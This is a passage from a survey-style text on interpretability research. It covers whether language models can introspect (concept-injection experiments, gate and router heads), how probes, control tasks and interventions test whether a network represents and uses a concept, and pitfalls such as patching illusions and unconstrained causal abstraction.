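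### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model can

One test of privileged access is whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict properties of the answers it would give to various prompts. They trained a second model to make the same predictions about the first, using the same records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which suggests that it had information the records did not contain.

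The model may have got this information without examining itself in any interesting way. Singh and colleagues point out, and Binder and colleagues acknowledge, that the model could simulate its answer internally and read the required property off the result. An outsider can't do this from the prompt alone, so it counts as privileged access. But the simulation reveals only what the model would answer, not the rule behind the answer, and an investigator can usually find out the answer by running the model.

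Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) got a more negative result in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Researchers can test whether a language model treats a sentence as grammatical by asking it or by measuring the probability it assigns to the sentence. If models could introspect on their knowledge of grammar, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. A model's answers did match its own probabilities best, but the similarity between models accounted for most of this advantage.

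This matters for the earlier comparison because every model is most similar to itself. A second model may predict the first one badly because it was trained differently and tends to process prompts differently, even if neither model has special access to its own workings. A fairer comparison would use a second model closely related to the first. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues tested existing abilities on a different subject.

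### Reporting numbers from inside the network

Other researchers have asked models about their activations directly. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave models short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that you hate her. For each description, they calculated how far the model's activations lay along a chosen direction and labelled the result high or low. They then gave the model a list of labelled descriptions and had it predict the labels of new ones. It did well, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

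Singh and colleagues suspected that the models could infer the labels from the descriptions alone. In one version of the task, the direction came from a classifier trained to detect wrongdoing from the activations, so a model could sort the descriptions by wrongdoing and ignore its activations. To test this, they shuffled the wrongdoing labels before training the classifier. The resulting direction was just as real a property of the activations but no longer corresponded to anything obvious in the text. The models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have scored by always giving the most common label.

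In another version, the researchers used the direction along which the activations varied most. They trained simple classifiers on the word embeddings, before the network had done any processing. These input-only classifiers did as well as the models or better.

They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which models had to report how strongly they internally favoured a true fact or a false claim in the prompt. There were three possible labels for each. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time about the true fact and 54% about the false claim. Classifiers that received only a pair of names, such as "Paris" and "Rome", were right 49% and 57% of the time.

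These results show that a fair test needs labels that are hard to work out from the input. A model that used its activations could get the same scores, so the results don't prove that these models failed to use theirs.

Geiping (2026) used labels of this kind in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*. Many recent language models contain groups of small sub-networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them to process each word. A typical question was which expert the router in layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". One of the models has 256 experts in each layer, so a blind guess would be right about 0.4% of the time. The text that models normally learn from doesn't contain the answer.

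Geiping trained models to answer such questions. Training changes a network's weights and therefore its routing, so he took each correct answer from the same run of the network in which the model answered. He also gave less weight to questions that a model could have answered from a table of common answers for each word. The models learned to answer most types of question, but not how much weight the router gave to its highest-weighted expert. When the routing changed during training, their answers mostly changed with it.

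Even so, the models may have inferred the router's likely choice from the same information the router used, rather than reading the decision itself. When two experts are almost tied, tiny rounding differences can determine which one wins. In these cases the models named one of the two but could not identify which had won, as we would expect if they were inferring the choice.

Geiping calls this ability proprioception, after the sense of where one's limbs are, and distinguishes it from introspection because an outsider can check every answer. An investigator who can check every answer doesn't need to ask the model, so training of this kind would be more useful if it also made models better at answering questions that nobody can check. So far there is little sign of that, although his models did slightly better on some existing tests of introspection.

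### How concept injection works

Concept injection creates an internal state that the experimenters know and the text does not reveal. A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and each layer adds its results to a running set of activations. Researchers can add something of their own to that set between two layers. The experiment has five steps:

1. Record the activations while the model processes a prompt about a concept, such as bread, and subtract its activations on neutral prompts. The difference is the concept's vector, v.
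2. Explain to the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials.
3. On the injection trials, replace the activations h at a chosen layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength. On the control trials, change nothing.
4. Ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
5. Count how often it reports an injection when there was one, how often it does so when there was none, and how often it names the right concept.

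The prompt is the same on trials with and without an injection. If the model reports injections more often when they happen, the change in its activations must have caused the difference. This is direct evidence, which ordinary questions can't provide, that the model's reports depend on its internal state.

In one of Lindsey's trials, the injected vector came from text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting at the start of its answer, before it had written anything that could have let it infer the concept. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They were the most capable models he tested, and the others did worse.

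Lindsey warns that researchers can verify only whether the model detected the injected concept and named it correctly. The model's description of the injected thought as overly intense may be made up. Injection also puts a model in a situation that never occurs in normal use.

Lindsey also ran an experiment that was closer to normal use. He made a model's answer begin with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally replied that the word was an accident. When he injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that the model at least sometimes checks its earlier activations to determine whether an output was its own. The most important layer for this ability was different from the most important layer for detecting injected thoughts, so models may have several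 narrow mechanisms for self-report.

### Detecting a concept without identifying it

Detecting that something is there and identifying it turn out to be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The results depended heavily on the layer:

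| Model | Injections detected | Concepts correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% |
| Llama | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% |

These rates leave out garbled and irrelevant answers. Neither model reported an injection on any control trial, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. With no false alarms in 30 trials, Qwen's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%.

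When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Other wrong answers tended to be common words for concrete, pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial information about the concept, we would expect more of their wrong answers to be related to it. Qwen also gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked simply to name a word, so "apple" seems to be its default when it has no information about which word to produce.

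Lederman and Mahowald argue that the injection's direct effect on what a model writes is enough to explain why models sometimes name the right concept. In most of these experiments, the injection continues while the model writes its answer, and adding the vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread". When they stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen mentioned the concept far less often. In another test, making the concept's name appear in the conversation before the question raised Qwen's naming rate by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. In their account, which they compare with Nisbett and Wilson's, the model picks up a real signal that something is unusual and then invents a story about what it is.

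A bias towards answering "yes" could produce the same detection rates, so Lederman and Mahowald tested for this too. Injection had little effect on answers to simple questions with obvious answers. But at many layers, the models were as likely to report that a researcher had injected a thought into a different model as into themselves. Even at one of the better layers, under strong injection, Qwen reported feeling that it had hands in 29% of trials and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. At those layers, it still reported thoughts injected into itself more often than any of these, so the bias doesn't explain all of its detections, but the raw rates clearly overstate its ability to detect injections.

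A model's activations can also contain a detection signal that doesn't show in its answers. Researchers can apply a network's final step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to the activations of an earlier layer. In trials where the models denied any injection, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in control trials, but it fell in the late layers. On unrelated questions, injection lowered the ratio, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the rise. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) likewise found detection signals inside a model that denied injections in its answers.

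Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also argue that models have some internal information about which concept was injected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection itself makes the concept's name more likely, so a higher probability for the name is not evidence that the model recognised the concept. The disagreement is unresolved. Either way, a model's denial that a concept was injected is poor evidence that nothing inside it registered the injection.

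### The mechanisms behind a detection

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of a network that produce these reports, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They describe a two-stage process. "Gate" features, patterns of activity in the later layers, make the model answer "no" by default. "Evidence carrier" features in earlier layers respond to the injected vector and suppress the gates, so the model can answer "yes". Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on a common set of gates. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in still later layers, which fits the difference between detection and naming in the answers.

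The ability to detect injections appears late in training. Before training as an assistant, Gemma reported injections in 42.3% of trials without one and in about 40% of trials with one, so its answers did not indicate whether an injection had occurred. The researchers compared the stages of training in another model, OLMo. The ability appeared with direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to prefer the better one. Training the model to imitate good answers did not produce it. The subject of the pairs made little difference.

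Training also seems to suppress the reports. Models learn to decline some requests, and perhaps also to deny that they have thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The wording matters too. When the researchers asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual, without first telling it about injections, it detected fewer injections and made more false alarms. An investigator with a deployed model would usually have to question it under similar conditions.

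Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, point out that the features in this work come from a separately trained approximation of the network, and that another language model scores the answers. They designed a task that avoids both weaknesses. The prompt lists ten words. The researchers inject a concept vector at one of the words, or nowhere, and the model must answer with that word's label or "none". They score only the first fragment of the answer, so the model can't use text it has already written as evidence.

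| Model | Injected word correctly located | "None" when nothing was injected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Zou and colleagues found two groups of attention heads that produce a model's answers about whether an injection occurred and at which word. In each model, 32 gate heads in the middle layers influence whether the model reports an injection, and one or two router heads in a later layer influence which word it names. The researchers then ran a model without an injection, but replaced its gate heads' output with output from an injection at one word and its router heads' output with output from an injection at another. The model named the router heads' word in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 3% to 5%. Guessing among the ten words would give 10%. When the researchers made an injection but replaced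 the gate heads' output with output from a run without one, the model mostly answered "none", even though the router heads' output still contained the injection's location.

The concepts in this experiment were the 300 that worked best out of a large vocabulary, so the success rates don't apply to concepts in general. This selection also makes one of the controls harder to interpret. When Zou and colleagues injected random vectors of the same size, the models located almost none of them. The researchers conclude that the mechanism responds to concepts and not to just any disturbance. But they tuned the layer and strength on concept vectors and then kept the best concepts, with no similar selection among random vectors.

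Their result can be consistent with the claim that detection is content-agnostic, because a concept may affect whether the model detects it without the model being able to report the concept. Similarly, a smoke alarm may respond to only some kinds of smoke but make the same sound for each of them.

### Mistaking a manipulated prompt for an injection

The reports may track something even less specific than an injection. In the usual experiment, a trial is either normal or includes an injection, so "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. To separate the two claims, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone and put a long passage in the prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept.

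When the only options were "injection" and "no injection", Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 10.9% of injection trials and 48.5% of gaslight trials. It never reported one on normal trials, so it would have appeared to detect injections in the usual design.

The researchers then added a third option, a manipulated prompt. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | "Neither" | "Injection" | "Manipulated prompt" |
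|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

When there was an injection, Llama was almost as likely to attribute it to the prompt as to identify it correctly. It did no better with the other wording, where it mostly chose "injection" regardless of what had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that these models at best detect irregularities in general, and that there is no evidence that they monitor their activations.

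The table is a little more favourable to Llama than that. Llama answered "injection" more than twice as often after an injection as after a manipulated prompt, so its answers contained some information about the source. It also missed most of the manipulated prompts, even though it could read them, so some of its errors may come from misunderstanding the task. The layer may also have mattered. Injection worked best in Llama at layer 2 of 80, where a change to the activations may closely resemble a change to the words. Lindsey found that detection in Claude was strongest about two-thirds of the way through the network. Claude could also report an injected concept and copy the text at the same position, which suggests that it can distinguish the two.

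Zou and colleagues question whether anomaly detection is a rival explanation. They argue that noticing an internal anomaly counts as introspective access under Lindsey's conditions if the report is grounded, doesn't depend on text the model has written, and isn't a direct translation of the anomaly into words. They cite the gate heads as evidence for the last condition, because a signal about the location was not enough to produce a report while the gate heads had their normal output. When they replaced words in the prompt with the concept words, without any injection, the models rarely pointed to the replacements, so the models were not simply looking for words that seemed out of place.

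Much of this dispute is about which mechanisms should be called "introspection". Singh and colleagues could accept that the gate heads exist and still describe them as an elaborate thermostat. Both sides agree that a change inside the network can cause a report about it, and neither disputes that such a report may contain little more than the fact that something is unusual.

### From an active concept to a rule

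Even a model that always named the injected concept might be unable to report which rule it follows. Suppose the photograph sorter has learned "tank and sunny" and can report every concept that is active while it processes a picture. For a tank in sunshine, it would report a tank and sunshine, and probably trees, grass and sky, but the list wouldn't show which of these affected the answer. For a tank under cloud, it would report a tank and answer "no". A rule connects what the system detects with how it answers, including for pictures it isn't processing. An investigator could try to infer the rule from many such reports, but only if each one were fairly reliable.

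An injected concept also stands out because it doesn't belong in the context. If models detect injections by noticing anomalies, the same ability would not help them notice a shortcut, which is part of the network's ordinary processing of every photograph.

Atkinson and colleagues studied reports about rules directly. They used the preference setting that Plunkett and colleagues devised, and fine-tuned Qwen3 models to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Each character had random weights for five attributes of the options, as when Gregor Samsa chooses a washing machine. The training included only choices, never statements about the weights.

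The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to follow the trained preferences long before it could describe its choices accurately. After 1,000 training steps, the weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the trained preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. An investigator who asked the model after 1,000 steps would have got a poor description of a rule it was already following well.

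Smaller Qwen models also learned to choose well, but their reports did not become accurate. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models tended to report the opposite of what they chose, and nobody has explained why. The results also depend on how the model answers. In a single run where the 32-billion-parameter model could reason in writing first, its reports were fairly faithful even at the early stages.

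Because the weights were random, the later reports could not have come from common sense. But the model might have learned a habit of choosing quiet washing machines for Gregor Samsa and, separately, a fact about him that it used only when someone asked. The report would then be faithful without being grounded in the process that makes the choices. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues looked at where the model stored the preferences.

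Researchers removed the fine-tuning from one layer after another and measured the effect on choices and reports. In the newer version of the model, both depended on layers about five or six places earlier than in the older version. Perhaps the network already has mechanisms for putting information into words, and these can use a preference only if it is available in an early enough layer.

An experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model supports this idea. When the researchers fine-tuned all 40 layers, the model chose well but could not describe its preferences. When they fine-tuned only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers and froze the rest, the model still chose well and its reports became much more faithful. Fine-tuning only the later layers never had this effect, so the improvement did not come simply from training fewer weights. The same behaviour can therefore be easy or hard for a model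 to report, depending on which layers training stores it in.

Atkinson and colleagues then tested whether choices and reports share a cause. They added a small set of new weights to each version of the 32-billion-parameter model and trained it on one new character. They repeated this with other characters and kept 32 pairs of models in which both chose well but only the one built on the later version gave faithful reports. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the new weights contributed to its choices and how much to its reports. They measured the similarity of the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

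The average similarity was 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones. Contributions to reports peaked at layer 38 in both groups. Contributions to choices also peaked there in the faithful models, but peaked at layer 49 in the unfaithful ones. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. This is causal evidence that their reports and choices draw on some of the same weights.

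The measure doesn't require anyone to understand the report, so in principle it could work for claims nobody can check against behaviour. At present it can distinguish groups of models but not individual models, because the scores overlap. Atkinson and colleagues treat a high score as evidence of faithfulness but don't treat a low score as strong evidence against it. A faithful model with a low score might be what they call a correct confabulator, a model whose reports are accurate but don't come from the process they describe.

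Some of the difference in similarity may also come from other effects of the longer training, because all the faithful models were built on the later version and all the unfaithful ones on the earlier version. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the 100 characters within the earlier version. Similarity was higher for characters with more faithful reports, but the correlation was only 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.38). An investigator with a single deployed model would similarly be comparing reports within one model, and a correlation this weak would be little help in deciding which to believe.

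## Testing whether a named concept is represented and used

An investigator who suspects that a photograph classifier responds to brightness instead of tanks can look for both concepts in its activations. In the Persuasion interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, a computer scientist, distinguishes what information a network has from what it does with that information. Investigators use probes to study what a network represents and interventions to study what it uses.

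### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input and predicts a property that the investigator has named. Building a tank probe takes four steps:

1. Collect photographs that people have labelled as showing a tank or not.
2. Run the network on each photograph, without changing its weights, and record its activations at one layer.
3. Train the probe to predict the labels of some of the photographs from these activations.
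4. Score the probe on the rest.

The most common type is a linear probe. If h is the list of activations, the probe's estimate of the probability that the photograph shows a tank is

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w contains one weight for each activation, w · h is the sum of the activations multiplied by their weights, and b is a constant. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b. The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations, often called the concept's direction. The probe's estimate depends only on how far the activations lie along this direction.

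A more complicated probe might compute a concept that the network doesn't represent. The pixels of a photograph contain all the information needed to detect a tank, but we wouldn't say they represent tanks. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation preserves everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. A linear probe is less able to do this, but it may miss a concept that the network represents non-linearly, so its failure doesn't prove that the concept is absent.

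Researchers usually train a separate probe at each layer, because a concept may be hard to read in the early layers, clear in the middle and faint near the end. The best score out of 40 layers will be a little too high, so it is safer to choose the layer using one set of photographs and report its score on another.

The choice of photographs matters even more. In the four-rule example, a tank probe and a sunshine probe trained on the classifier's training photographs would have identical labels, so they would be the same probe. The investigator also needs photographs of tanks in cloudy weather and of empty scenes in sunshine, both to train the probe and to score it.

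In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on XSTest, a set of prompts in which the safe ones deliberately contain alarming words. The probes beat a classifier that saw only the prompts' text by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. Tsatsos notes that how much a probe improves on a text-only classifier depends on the test set, so a high score on easier prompts might reflect little more than their vocabulary.

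### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang invented the control task to measure how much of a probe's score comes from the probe's own ability to learn. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one random tag, so "cat" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. ELMo's training did not involve these assignments, so a probe could learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

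| Probe | Layer of ELMo | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | First | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The probe with a hidden layer was slightly more accurate than the linear probe, but it also memorised arbitrary tags very well, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy.

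Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Judging by accuracy alone, ELMo's first layer seems to represent parts of speech slightly better than its second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity may simply be easier to read from the first layer, and a probe can guess most parts of speech from the word.

The control task's random labels must follow a pattern the probe can memorise and reuse. If every occurrence of "cat" had its own random tag, nothing the probe memorised would help it with new sentences, so all probes would score at chance on the control task and look highly selective. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probed for geographical facts such as shared borders, used randomly shuffled labels. Shuffling shows what a probe could score when there is no real relationship to learn, but it may not reveal memorisation if the test items are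 all new.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. This is reasonable only if the control task includes the shortcut the probe is likely to take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes had to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when researchers copied them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gave each position a random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control.

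Control accuracy also depends on the representation, as the difference between ELMo's two layers shows. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy can be attributed to the probe alone. Its method, which probes a model by prompting it, reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task. By selectivity, it would rank last among the methods compared, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite.

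### Represented but not needed

Even a highly selective probe can't show that a network uses the concept. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in these pairs, so it could not help with the task. They trained other networks on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both groups for tense.

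The results were almost identical. For one type of network, the probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy when tense had been useless in training and 82.9% when it had varied, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers put different verbs in the probe's training and test data so that the probe could not rely on memorising the tense of each verb.

Much of this information came from word embeddings pretrained on other text. When the researchers started with random embeddings instead, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64% but remained similar for the two groups. In a simpler experiment, networks compared the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks represented less of this information.

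These were small networks of a kind that transformers have since replaced. The problem is probably greater in a modern system, which has usually learned from a huge range of data before anyone trains it for a particular task. An image network trained on a million varied pictures may represent tanks well and still learn to sort the Army's photographs by brightness.

Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can be more informative. If suppressing a property in the network doesn't change how well the network performs a task, the network does not need that property for the task.

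### Four ways to test for use

In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors to test which concepts affect an image classifier's answers. To find out whether stripes matter to a classifier's recognition of zebras, an investigator trains a linear probe to tell striped pictures from random ones. The probe's direction, v, is the concept activation vector. For each zebra picture, the investigator then calculates how the classifier's zebra score, f, would change if the activations moved a tiny distance along v:

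sensitivity = ∇f(h) · v

The result for the whole class is the share of zebra pictures with a positive sensitivity. The investigator repeats this with vectors trained on random sets of pictures, because even a meaningless direction can produce a high share. The share depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so a picture in which stripes barely affect the score counts as much as one in which they determine it. The sensitivity also measures only the effect of a tiny change, and removing the stripes altogether could have a quite different effect.

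Larger interventions change the activations and run the rest of the network on the result. With u as the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, the three main types are:

- Ablation removes the concept: h′ = h − ((h − m) · u)u, where m is the average of the activations over many inputs. Every input then has the same, average value along u.
- Patching copies the concept from another input: h′ = h + ((h₂ − h) · u)u, where h₂ is the list of activations for the second input. Everything at right angles to u stays the same.
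- Steering adds the concept with strength α, as in concept injection: h′ = h + αu.

Ablation tests whether the network needs information along u. Patching tests whether the particular value matters, using values that occur for real inputs. Steering tests whether increasing the concept shifts the answer in a certain direction, but a large α can produce activations unlike any the network normally computes. So a model that outputs "tank" under strong steering might never ordinarily use u.

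### Two probes and one classifier

Suppose a classifier has learned from photographs of bright scenes with tanks and dim scenes without them. An investigator photographs 200 sites ten times each, with 50 sites for each combination of tank or no tank and bright or dim. For the control task, the investigator tosses a coin for each site and gives all ten of its photographs the resulting label. The investigator trains the probes on eight photographs from every site and tests them on the other two.

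The investigator reports each linear probe at the layer where it did best:

| Concept | Layer | Probe accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | After removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 2 | 95% | 90% | 5 | No change |
| Brightness | 10 | 93% | 60% | 33 | Accuracy falls to chance |

The controls differ because layer 2 still contains many details that identify a site, while layer 10 contains fewer. A brightness probe at layer 2 would have the same 90% control.

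The tank probe's 95% score shows that someone could use layer 2 to predict which of these photographs contain tanks. The 90% score shows that a probe at that layer can memorise arbitrary facts about sites, so the tank probe may have memorised which sites have tanks. It may not have, since tanks and sites could both be easy to read from layer 2. The investigator can find out by testing the tank probe on sites that were not in its training data. If it still scores 95%, memorising sites can't be the explanation.

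The brightness probe's score of 93% is the lower of the two, but it is stronger evidence of a representation because memorising sites at layer 10 does little better than guessing. However, the probe may be detecting something that accompanies brightness, such as strong shadows. The two selectivity figures also come from different layers, so they don't show that the network represents brightness more strongly than tanks.

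Removing the tank direction from layer 2 leaves all the classifier's answers unchanged. This suggests that the classifier doesn't use the tank concept, but the tank information might survive in other directions. To check, the investigator should train a new tank probe on the altered activations. If the new probe still detects tanks at unfamiliar sites, removing the direction did not remove the concept, and the result is inconclusive.

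The investigator has to measure the fall to chance on bright tanks and dim empty scenes, where the classifier was almost always right before, because a pure brightness detector would already score 50% on all 2,000 photographs. The fall suggests that the classifier depends on something along the brightness direction, but the ablation could also have broken the network in some general way. The investigator should therefore remove random directions of similar importance for comparison.

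The fall also doesn't show that brightness is the whole rule, because a classifier that had learned "tank and bright" would fail too. Patching is more specific. If copying the brightness value from a dim photograph into a bright one changes the answer from "yes" to "no", and copying a bright value into a dim photograph changes it from "no" to "yes" even when there is no tank, the rule is probably brightness. Without any intervention, the classifier should then also answer "no" to dim photographs of tanks and "yes" to bright photographs of empty scenes.

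### How patching can create an illusion

Patching can make a network seem to use a concept that it does not use. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) explain that this can happen when the patched direction combines two parts. One part is correlated with the concept but disconnected from the output. The other can affect the output but is dormant, meaning that it hardly varies on real inputs.

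A small example shows the arithmetic. A classifier has three activations:

- a is 1 if the photograph shows a tank and −1 if it doesn't. No later layer uses it.
- b is 0 for every real photograph.
- c is 1 if the photograph is bright and −1 if it is dim.

The classifier outputs "yes" when c + 2b is above zero, so on real photographs it responds only to brightness. For a dim scene without a tank, (a, b, c) = (−1, 0, −1) and the output is "no". The investigator patches in the value from a photograph of a tank along the direction halfway between a and b. The two photographs differ by 2 in a and by 0 in b. Projecting this difference onto the patched direction gives 1 in each, so the activations become (0, 1, −1). Now c + 2b = 1, and the output changes to "yes".

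The classifier appears to have responded to the tank. But patching a alone would have no effect because nothing uses it, and neither would patching b alone, because b is 0 in both photographs. The intervention used information about the tank from a to set b to a value that never occurs. An investigator can check for this by patching a and b separately and comparing the altered activations with normal ones.

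A computer search for the direction along which patching works best can find such a diagonal without researchers intending it, because the search selects directions by their effect, regardless of how that effect comes about. Makelov and colleagues expect that suitable dormant directions are likely to exist in any large space of activations.

### When almost any algorithm fits

Researchers often test a whole algorithm instead of a single concept, an approach called causal abstraction. They write down the steps they think a network follows and match each intermediate result to part of the network's activations. They then copy that part's values from a run on one input into a run on another, and check whether the network's output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap. The share of swaps that match is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

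The activations rarely correspond neatly to the steps of an algorithm, so researchers first transform them with a reversible function called an alignment map. A method called distributed alignment search trains this map to make the algorithm's predictions correct. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without such a restriction, almost any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it. The proof mainly assumes that each layer preserves all the information in the input and that some setting of the activations can produce each possible output. A flexible enough map can then compute the algorithm's intermediate result from the input and set the activations to produce the required output, so the map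 performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

They also tried this on language models, which had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the person who isn't the giver. With non-linear maps, the algorithm perfectly matched even models with random weights, which could not do the task. With linear maps, it came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

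The proof guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn one that works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the maps failed on the new names. They conclude that generalisation should be central to such tests. But their maps generalised to new sentences with names used in training, so a held-out test set similar to the training data would not have exposed the problem.

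Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend the general approach in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They compare the difficulty to an old philosophical argument that, with a loose enough mapping, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. The usual response is to restrict the mappings, and they argue that the choice of restrictions is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. For an investigator, this means fixing the type of mapping in advance, then testing the mapping on cases that differ from those used to find it.

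Even when the maps are restricted to linear ones, a test can suggest that a model uses a concept it does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" after "the key" and "are" after "the keys". They then add a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections, so the model's behaviour does not change. A linear map can link this neuron to the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Patching then makes it look as if the model uses "is" for masculine subjects and "are" for feminine ones.

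They call this a parasite feature, and they found examples in pretrained models doing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues had replied to Makelov and colleagues in 2024 that there is nothing inherently wrong with an intervention that uses parts of a network that normally have no effect. That is a fair defence if the aim is to control a model, but it is less helpful for finding out which concept the model learned. The parasite feature also differs from the earlier illusion because the direction that controls the verb is active in normal use, so checking for unusual activations might miss it.

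### Othello boards and planetary orbits

Othello-GPT is the best-known case of a decoded concept passing an intervention test. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained this transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Using probes, they could still read from its activations which squares were empty, black or white. They then altered the activations so that the probes indicated a different board. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when that board could not arise in a real game.

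Linear probes had worked poorly on a network trained to predict Othello moves when the pieces were labeled "black" and "white". Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that linear probes work well if the labels are "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. An investigator who names a concept slightly differently from the way the network represents it may wrongly conclude that it isn't there.

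In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked instead whether a network relies on such a concept when it learns something new. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting their suns. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The simulations followed Newton's laws, so the network might have learned those laws.

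To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet, then used a program to find a formula that fitted its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. When the researchers gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered the correct law.

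The result is less surprising than it sounds, because a good set of geometric rules would fit the training data as well as Newton's law. Kepler described planetary orbits accurately as ellipses before Newton explained them, and the simulations left out the forces between planets. A planet's own mass also has very little effect on its orbit when its sun is much heavier, so the network had little chance to learn the role of that mass. But distance is visible in the data, and three of the five formulas left it out.

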